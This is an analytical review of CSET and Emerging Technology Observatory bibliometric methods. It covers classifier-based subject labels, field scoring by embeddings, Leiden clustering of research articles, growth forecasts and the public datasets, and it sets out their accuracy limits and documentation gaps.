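The last column follows from precision and recall. The number of correct labels equals precision times the number of labelled articles, and it also equals recall times the true number of relevant articles. The labelled total divided by the true total is therefore recall divided by precision. For chips this is 0.73/0.86, or 0.85. Aiken and colleagues found 1,198,381 chip articles, so at these rates about 170,000 of them were wrongly labelled and about 380,000 relevant articles were missed.

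The perfect recall for language models should be treated with caution, because Aiken and colleagues do not give the size of their test samples, and few papers in a random sample would have been about language models. If the sample had 20 such papers and the model found them all, its true recall could still be as low as 86%. The filters can also lower recall. However good the prompts are, a language model paper that the AI classifier rejects can't get the label unless the separate language classifier accepts it, as it does for many of these papers.

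It is also unclear which model ETO now uses to label articles. As of August 2026, its documentation still lists Gemini 1.5 Flash, but Google Cloud retired the two versions of that model in May and September 2025 and says retired models are no longer accessible. Google's recommended replacement, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was due for retirement in June 2026. If ETO has labelled new articles since September 2025, it must have switched models, and it has published no scores for a successor. A newer model may well be more accurate, but it could also draw the boundaries of each subject differently.

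Aiken and colleagues found 58,764 articles on language model development from 2010 onward. In 2026 the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) reported more than 130,000 on large language models from 2019 to 2024 alone. Part of the increase is surely real, since the field was growing fast and the earlier count could not have included all of 2024. A change in the model used to label articles may explain some of the rest, but ETO has not said whether it does.

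The label also seems to cover more than its name suggests. ETO reports that the number of labelled articles grew by 886% from 2019 to 2024. Unless an earlier year had more labelled articles than 2024, at least 2,500 articles from 2019 must have the label, a year before GPT-3 appeared. Many of them were presumably about smaller models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018.

Which country leads in AI research depends on the label. Among articles from 2019 to 2024, ETO attributes 29% of those on language models to China and 15% to the United States. For AI safety, the shares are 12% for China and 21% for the United States.

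### Scoring articles against academic fields

CSET scores every article on ordinary academic subjects instead of giving it a yes-or-no label for each. Its subject scheme has 19 disciplines, such as biology, and 281 fields, such as radiochemistry. Nine fields of special interest, including AI, semiconductors and virology, are divided further into 102 subfields and 706 topics. Microsoft researchers built the original scheme by extracting concepts from Wikipedia, and CSET has modified it.

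Toney-Wails and Dunham describe how the scoring worked in 2022:

1. For each field, CSET collects the text of its Wikipedia page and the titles and abstracts of the papers cited there. The page supplies a definition and the papers supply examples of research.
2. CSET turns each word into a list of numbers in two ways. TF-IDF gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare elsewhere. FastText, trained on the corpus, gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts.
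3. It adds up the numbers for all the words in the field's text and scales the result to a standard length. This is the field's embedding.
4. It does the same with each article's title and abstract.
5. It measures the similarity of each article to each field and averages the TF-IDF and fastText results.

The measure is cosine similarity. For a field embedding *f* and an article embedding *d*, it is:

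cos(*f*, *d*) = (*f* · *d*) / (‖*f*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The top of the formula multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for computing words and one for biology words. Computer science is (1, 0), biology is (0, 1), and an article on software for reading genomes is (4, 3). The article's length is √(4² + 3²) = 5 and each field's length is 1, so the article scores 4/5 = 0.8 for computer science and 3/5 = 0.6 for biology. An article of (8, 6) would get the same scores, because only the mix of words matters. Real fastText embeddings have 250 numbers, none with such a clear meaning.

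The method needs no hand-labelled articles, and CSET can refresh it when Wikipedia changes. But a field's definition depends on what Wikipedia's editors have written and cited. Adding up words discards their order, so the method can't distinguish "using AI to design chips" from "using chips to design AI". In their 2024 account of a larger version, Aiken and colleagues mention only fastText, so CSET may have dropped TF-IDF.

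CSET assigns each article its three highest-scoring disciplines and its three highest-scoring fields, however low the scores are, so a paper only about geometry gets two disciplines besides mathematics. In the Research Almanac, an article generally counts toward a subject if that subject is among its top three. The Emerging Technology Observatory calls this a liberal standard and acknowledges that it raises the totals. Adding up the Almanac's figures for different disciplines would count the same articles several times.

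### How well do the field scores work?

CSET had no collection of articles with known fields to test against, so Toney-Wails and Dunham looked at 127,257 papers from 13 leading AI conferences, nearly all of which should belong to computer science. Computer science was the top discipline for only 57% of them, and physics for 27%. Toney-Wails and Dunham do not explain the physics result. Shared mathematical vocabulary may be the cause, since machine learning papers also discuss energy, entropy and dynamics.

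Using three disciplines per article reduces the problem, because computer science may have ranked second for many of the physics papers. The narrower fields still did not do well, with recall of just 44% on AI conference papers in the 2023 comparison. CSET has since updated the field models, in late 2023 and August 2025, so current scores may be better.

The scores for Chinese text were weaker. Some disciplines with little in common, such as history and physics, had similar embeddings in Chinese. This has mattered less since the corpus lost CNKI.

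For the larger scheme, which comes from work by Gelles and Dunham (2024), Aiken and colleagues checked whether related fields had similar embeddings. Computer science was close to engineering, for instance, and biology was far from political science. This is reassuring about the fields, but it doesn't measure how often individual articles are assigned the right ones. ETO says the scores are reliable in aggregate but sometimes questionable for single articles.

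Users also can't compare scores across fields. Aiken and colleagues warn that two articles with different top disciplines are not necessarily equally relevant to those disciplines. Errors in an article's top fields can also cause errors in its top subfields and topics, because CSET picks these only from within the top fields. A paper on differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, can't get that topic unless computer security is among its top fields.

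### AI as a field and AI as a subject

In the corpus, AI is both a field within computer science and an emerging technology subject. A paper receives the field label only if AI ranks among its top three of 281 fields, while the subject label is a separate yes-or-no decision.

A hospital study that uses a neural network to find tumours in scans might have radiology, medical physics and cancer research as its top three fields. AI would not be among them, but the subject label can still mark the study as AI research. Conversely, a philosophical paper on machine reasoning may have AI among its top fields because it uses the same words as the Wikipedia page on AI, even if the classifier does not label it as AI research. The two methods can therefore produce similar totals from quite different articles, as they did in 2023. Only the field scores cover articles from before 2010.

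Some of ETO's figures combine subject labels with disciplines. The Almanac's "AI + medicine" page counts articles that have both the AI subject label and medicine as an assigned discipline. ETO found nearly 200,000 of them from 2019 to 2024, roughly 10% of English-language AI research. Because medicine need only be among an article's top three disciplines, some of these articles may have little to do with medicine. The chip label also depends on field scores, so a chip paper whose top three disciplines are wrong may never reach the language model.

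## Grouping articles into clusters and releasing the data

CSET also uses the links between articles to group them into research clusters, and only afterwards works out what each cluster is about. Labels cover only the subjects CSET chose in advance, but clusters can reveal topics that nobody thought to look for. The Emerging Technology Observatory's examples are machine learning models that predict air quality and ways of keeping power grids running during natural disasters.

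Clusters can also show differences within a label that a single figure, such as China's share of AI research, would hide. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) examined 600 large AI clusters. Authors in China contributed to 58% of the articles in a cluster on object detection but only 1% in a cluster on bias and fairness, where the US share was 48%.

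### Adding text similarity to citations

Until December 2025, CSET built its clusters from citations alone. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Big changes to the Map of Science*, some clusters contained articles on very different themes only because one cited another. CSET now also links articles with similar titles and abstracts. It measures similarity with embeddings from a multilingual model, so it can link a Chinese article and an English one even if neither cites the other.

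The announcement says that articles in a cluster cite one another and have similar text. The documentation describes one network that combines citation links and text-similarity links, so a strong link of one kind can presumably make up for the lack of the other. The documentation does not give the weight of each kind.

### Modularity and the Leiden algorithm

CSET looks for clusters with many links inside them and few to the outside. Modularity measures this by comparing the links inside each cluster with the number expected by chance:

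Q = Σ [ *L*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)² ]

The sum runs over all clusters. Here *m* is the number of links in the whole network, *L* is the number of links inside a given cluster, and *d* is the number of link ends that belong to that cluster's articles (every link has two ends).

For example, six articles could form two triangles joined by one link, for a total of seven links. If each triangle is a cluster, each has three internal links and seven link ends. Each contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or 0.179, for a total score of 0.357. The score is 0 if all six articles are in one cluster, and 0.122 if one of the two articles connecting the triangles is moved to the other triangle's cluster.

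The 2020 network had 1.4 billion links, far too many to try every possible split. CSET uses the Leiden algorithm, which researchers at Leiden University designed to find a good split quickly:

1. The algorithm starts with each article in its own cluster and moves articles, one at a time, to the neighbouring cluster that raises the score most.
2. It then divides each cluster into well-connected parts, so that no cluster consists of pieces with no link between them.
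3. It treats each part as a single item and repeats the process until no move raises the score.

Each run of the algorithm gradually improves a single clustering; it does not generate many random clusterings and pick the one with the highest modularity, as ETO's documentation says. Chance affects the order of the moves and some choices in the algorithm's second step, so two runs can produce different clusterings, and neither is sure to find the best possible one.

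The plain formula also can't produce clusters as small as CSET's. In the 2020 network, a typical cluster of 468 articles had about 24,000 link ends. Two such clusters would share only about 0.2 links by chance, so even one link between them would favour a merger. Producing smaller clusters requires a variant of the formula with a resolution setting, which controls cluster size. Rahkovsky and colleagues tried 20 settings and chose the one that came closest to their target of several hundred articles per cluster.

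The number of clusters is therefore largely a design choice. It was 126,915 in 2020, and CSET's *Map of Science* (2023) reports over 85,000. It is now about 91,000, so adding text similarity did not cause the overall fall.

### How CSET builds the clusters

The Emerging Technology Observatory describes the full procedure in its documentation for the clusters:

1. CSET builds the combined network of citations and text similarity.
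2. It sets aside articles that are too new or too poorly connected. An article stays if it is more than four years old and cites at least 10 others. It also stays if it is more than 1,000 days old, cites at least one article and has at least one citation.
3. It runs the Leiden algorithm five times and drops any link whose two articles share a cluster in fewer than three of the runs.
4. It runs the algorithm again on the remaining articles and links.
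5. It dissolves clusters with fewer than 50 articles and moves each of their articles to the remaining cluster with the strongest connection to it.
6. It adds the articles set aside in step 2 to clusters in the same way.

ETO's older documentation describes the three-out-of-five rule for citation links. It is unclear whether CSET applies the same threshold to text links.

### Stable clusters can still mix topics

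ETO reports that, on average, fewer than 1% of articles switch clusters from one run to the next. Some of this stability arises because CSET has already removed the links that make the runs differ. Stability also does not show that each cluster is about one topic, since the algorithm could group the same unrelated articles every time. ETO acknowledges that some clusters have no obvious theme, and Aiken and colleagues note that citation clusters do not correspond neatly to topics.

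An older test gives better evidence of whether clusters match topics. Rahkovsky and colleagues assumed that a review article usually covers one coherent topic, and checked which clusters contained the references of 1.6 million reviews. Only about 24% of the references were in the same cluster as the review that cited them. The clusters may have been narrower than the reviews, rather than mixing topics. Either way, the share barely changed between random runs, so a stable clustering can still match the topics of reviews poorly. ETO's documentation gives no comparable result for the current clusters.

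### New research does not shape the clusters

CSET last rebuilt the clusters in the second half of 2025, and only articles more than 1,000 days old could shape them. ETO does not say so, but this age rule implies that the clusters are based on work published before roughly late 2022 or early 2023.

Most of the research that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 came too late to affect the boundaries between clusters. A 2024 paper didn't affect them either, even if it had 5,000 citations. CSET attached it to the cluster with the strongest connection. If a topic first appeared in 2024, its papers are probably scattered across older clusters, and some of the growth in those clusters may come from the new topic.

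CSET continues to add new articles to the clusters about once a month. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Map of Science* gives its latest update as 15 October 2026. Users can't follow a cluster from one rebuild to the next, because the new clusters don't match the old ones and the ID numbers are arbitrary. Anyone who wants to follow a topic for several years should save a list of its articles rather than a cluster number.

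### Cluster subjects and generated titles

CSET gives each cluster the three disciplines and three fields that appear most often among its articles' own top three, counting only articles from the last 10 years. The Map's filters for emerging technology subjects use a threshold instead. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a search for computer vision returns every cluster in which at least 10% of the articles from the past five years have that label, so up to 90% of a cluster's recent articles may be about something else. Users can raise the threshold in the advanced filters. Rahkovsky and colleagues required more than 50% before they called a cluster AI.

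Until April 2026, the Map identified clusters only by a number and a list of key concepts. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *New update to the Map of Science* introduced a title and a one-sentence summary for each. To generate them, CSET gives Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, a small Google model, the cluster's main fields, its keywords and the titles of its 10 "core" articles, which have especially strong connections to the rest. CSET then uses a second prompt to reword the summary and keep it neutral and short.

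ETO says that this second step reduces made-up content and that staff also check some clusters by hand, but it gives no error rate. The model is also given only 10 article titles per cluster, while the average cluster has more than 2,000 articles if the Map covers at least 200 million. A cluster's title is a useful starting point, but anyone who plans to quote figures for a cluster should look at its articles first.

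### Forecasting extreme growth

The Map also flags clusters that ETO expects to grow unusually fast over the next three years. Rahkovsky and colleagues defined this "extreme growth" as a rise of at least 8% a year in a cluster's share of the world's articles, or about 26% over three years. ETO's documentation shortens this to 8% annual growth, which understates the threshold. If the world's output grows by 4% a year, a cluster needs about 12% more articles each year to raise its share by 8%.

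The 2021 model gave each cluster a score:

score = 0.473*P* + 0.292*G* + 0.113*J* + 0.1*C*

*P* is higher if the cluster's articles are recent, and *G* is higher if the cluster's share of world output peaked recently. *J* depends on how many of the cluster's articles appeared in 250 leading journals and conferences, and *C* is higher if the citations to its articles are recent. CSET put all four on a common scale, ranked the 55,975 clusters with at least 20 articles in the past year, and flagged the top 2,000.

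Rahkovsky and colleagues tested the model on three past periods between 2014 and 2019. They scored it by dividing correct forecasts by the sum of correct forecasts, false alarms and misses, and the average score was 0.17. With that score, about 29% of the model's flags would be right if it flagged as many clusters as actually had extreme growth. The average for AI clusters was 0.19, but individual scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.43, mainly because different random runs produced different AI clusters.

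The model did worse in use, with a precision of about 10%, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*. Whether that beats guessing depends on how common extreme growth is. If 3.6% of clusters have it, the share the 2021 model flagged, then 10% is almost three times the precision of picking clusters at random. If the share is close to 9%, the upper limit ETO gives for its newer data, the model was barely better than chance.

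ETO has since replaced it with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, such as its age and number of international collaborations. ETO trained the network on 80% of the clusters, tested it on the other 20%, and reports "huge gains in predictive power". However, the test clusters cover the same years as the training clusters, so the test does not show how well the network predicts a later period.

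Hindsight may also have helped the forecasts. If ETO used the current clusters throughout the historical data, a forecast for 2015 relied on groupings that nobody could have made in 2015. Rahkovsky and colleagues avoided this problem by clustering historical snapshots of the data. The network now flags about 8% of clusters. Its July 2026 forecasts cover 2026 to 2028, so nobody can fully check them before 2029.

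### What ETO has made public

Licences prevent ETO from publishing the raw corpus, but it releases several datasets derived from it.

| Release | Public since | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex | April 2024 | Subject labels and detected languages for OpenAlex works |
| Research and Patent Clusters Dataset | July 2026 | About 91,000 research clusters and 116,000 patent clusters, with titles, summaries, top papers or patents, and leading organizations |
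| Country AI Activity Metrics | 2024 or earlier | National figures for AI research, patents and private investment |

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Direct access to our data* also lists datasets on companies and on research collaboration between countries. CSET has public code repositories for merging records, classifying emerging technologies, producing the Overlay and forecasting growth. Outsiders can read the code to see how these steps work, but they can't rerun the merge without the licensed records.

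The documentation doesn't make clear how much of each cluster the new dataset contains. According to the overview, it includes the publications in each cluster, but the list of data fields has only the top papers. With only the top papers, users could not calculate, for example, what share of a cluster is about AI safety.

### Counting AI articles with the Overlay

The Overlay is the most useful release for checking a figure. The May 2026 version from CSET (2026) is a 2.8 GB compressed file with one record for each OpenAlex work. To count the AI articles from 2023, a user would:

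1. download the Overlay and note its version number
2. match its records to OpenAlex by work ID, since the Overlay has no dates, document types or countries
3. keep the works from 2023 and the document types of interest
4. count separately the works where the field "is_ai" is true, false or missing

The file omits empty fields, so a program that treats a missing field as false will label articles "not AI" without warning, even though a missing value does not mean that.

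Suppose a country has 1,000 works, of which 30 are labelled AI, 570 are labelled not AI and 400 have no label. AI makes up 5% of the labelled works (30 out of 600). Counting the unlabelled works as "not AI" would give 3%. The share for all 1,000 works can't be calculated from the labels alone, because the number of AI works among the other 400 is unknown.

The Emerging Technology Observatory leaves the AI safety field empty whenever a work does not have the AI label. An empty field can therefore mean either that the models classified the work as not AI or that they never classified it. The "is_ai" field distinguishes the two cases. AI safety's share of AI research is the number of works labelled AI safety divided by the number labelled AI.

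### Which figures can an outsider reproduce?

| Figure | Can an outsider reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| AI-labelled works in OpenAlex, by year | Yes |
| AI's share of a country's classified works in OpenAlex | Yes, with OpenAlex's affiliations |
| A country's AI total in the Research Almanac | Only roughly |
| Articles on AI and medicine | Not from the Overlay alone |
| The size of the corpus and its rate of merging errors | No |
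| The clusters and how often articles switch between them | No |

The Almanac totals can't match the Overlay's exactly because the corpus includes sources besides OpenAlex, merges duplicates and uses CSET's own system for affiliations. If the Overlay shows a similar trend to the Almanac's, that would still be good evidence that the merging didn't cause it. It would not be independent evidence about the labels, because both datasets get them from the same classifiers.

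The count for AI and medicine also depends on field scores. Aiken and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they share each publication's top fields in open datasets, but the Overlay's documentation lists no column for these fields.

### Outdated and inconsistent documentation

ETO does not always update its pages when it releases new data. The Map's documentation still describes the cluster data as not public, although according to the dataset's own page, anyone can download it from Zenodo, a public data repository. An older page on the clusters, still online, lists 5% of clusters as forecast to have extreme growth, instead of 8%. ETO's pages also give different dates for the last rebuild of the clusters, either December 2025 or the summer or fall of that year. On most of these points, the page for the July 2026 dataset is the safest source.

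ETO says it updates the Overlay monthly, but the version numbers suggest a slower pace. Version 5.7.0 came out on 25 December 2024 (CSET, 2024), version 5.14.0 on 16 October 2025 (CSET, 2025), and version 5.17.0 on 25 May 2026. If every update gets a new number, ETO made 10 updates in those 17 months, with only three in the last seven months.

### Outside use of the AI counts

Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) uses CSET's data for 2016 to 2024 and warns of the gaps in non-English and Chinese research. An article with authors in several countries counts once for each country, so the country counts add up to more than the world total.

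Stanford HAI's AI Index also used to rely on CSET. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* credits CSET for its publication counts, which end in 2022. The 2025 edition switched to OpenAlex and a different classifier, and the 2026 edition uses the same method.

The 2025 edition of the AI Index says that its new numbers differ "slightly" from earlier ones, but some changed a great deal. CSET's data had about 233,000 AI journal articles for 2022. The new method's total for that year works out to about 203,000, even including conference papers and preprints. One likely reason is that the new method covers only computer science papers. A chart that joins CSET's figures up to 2022 to the AI Index's later figures would therefore show a false drop in AI journal articles.
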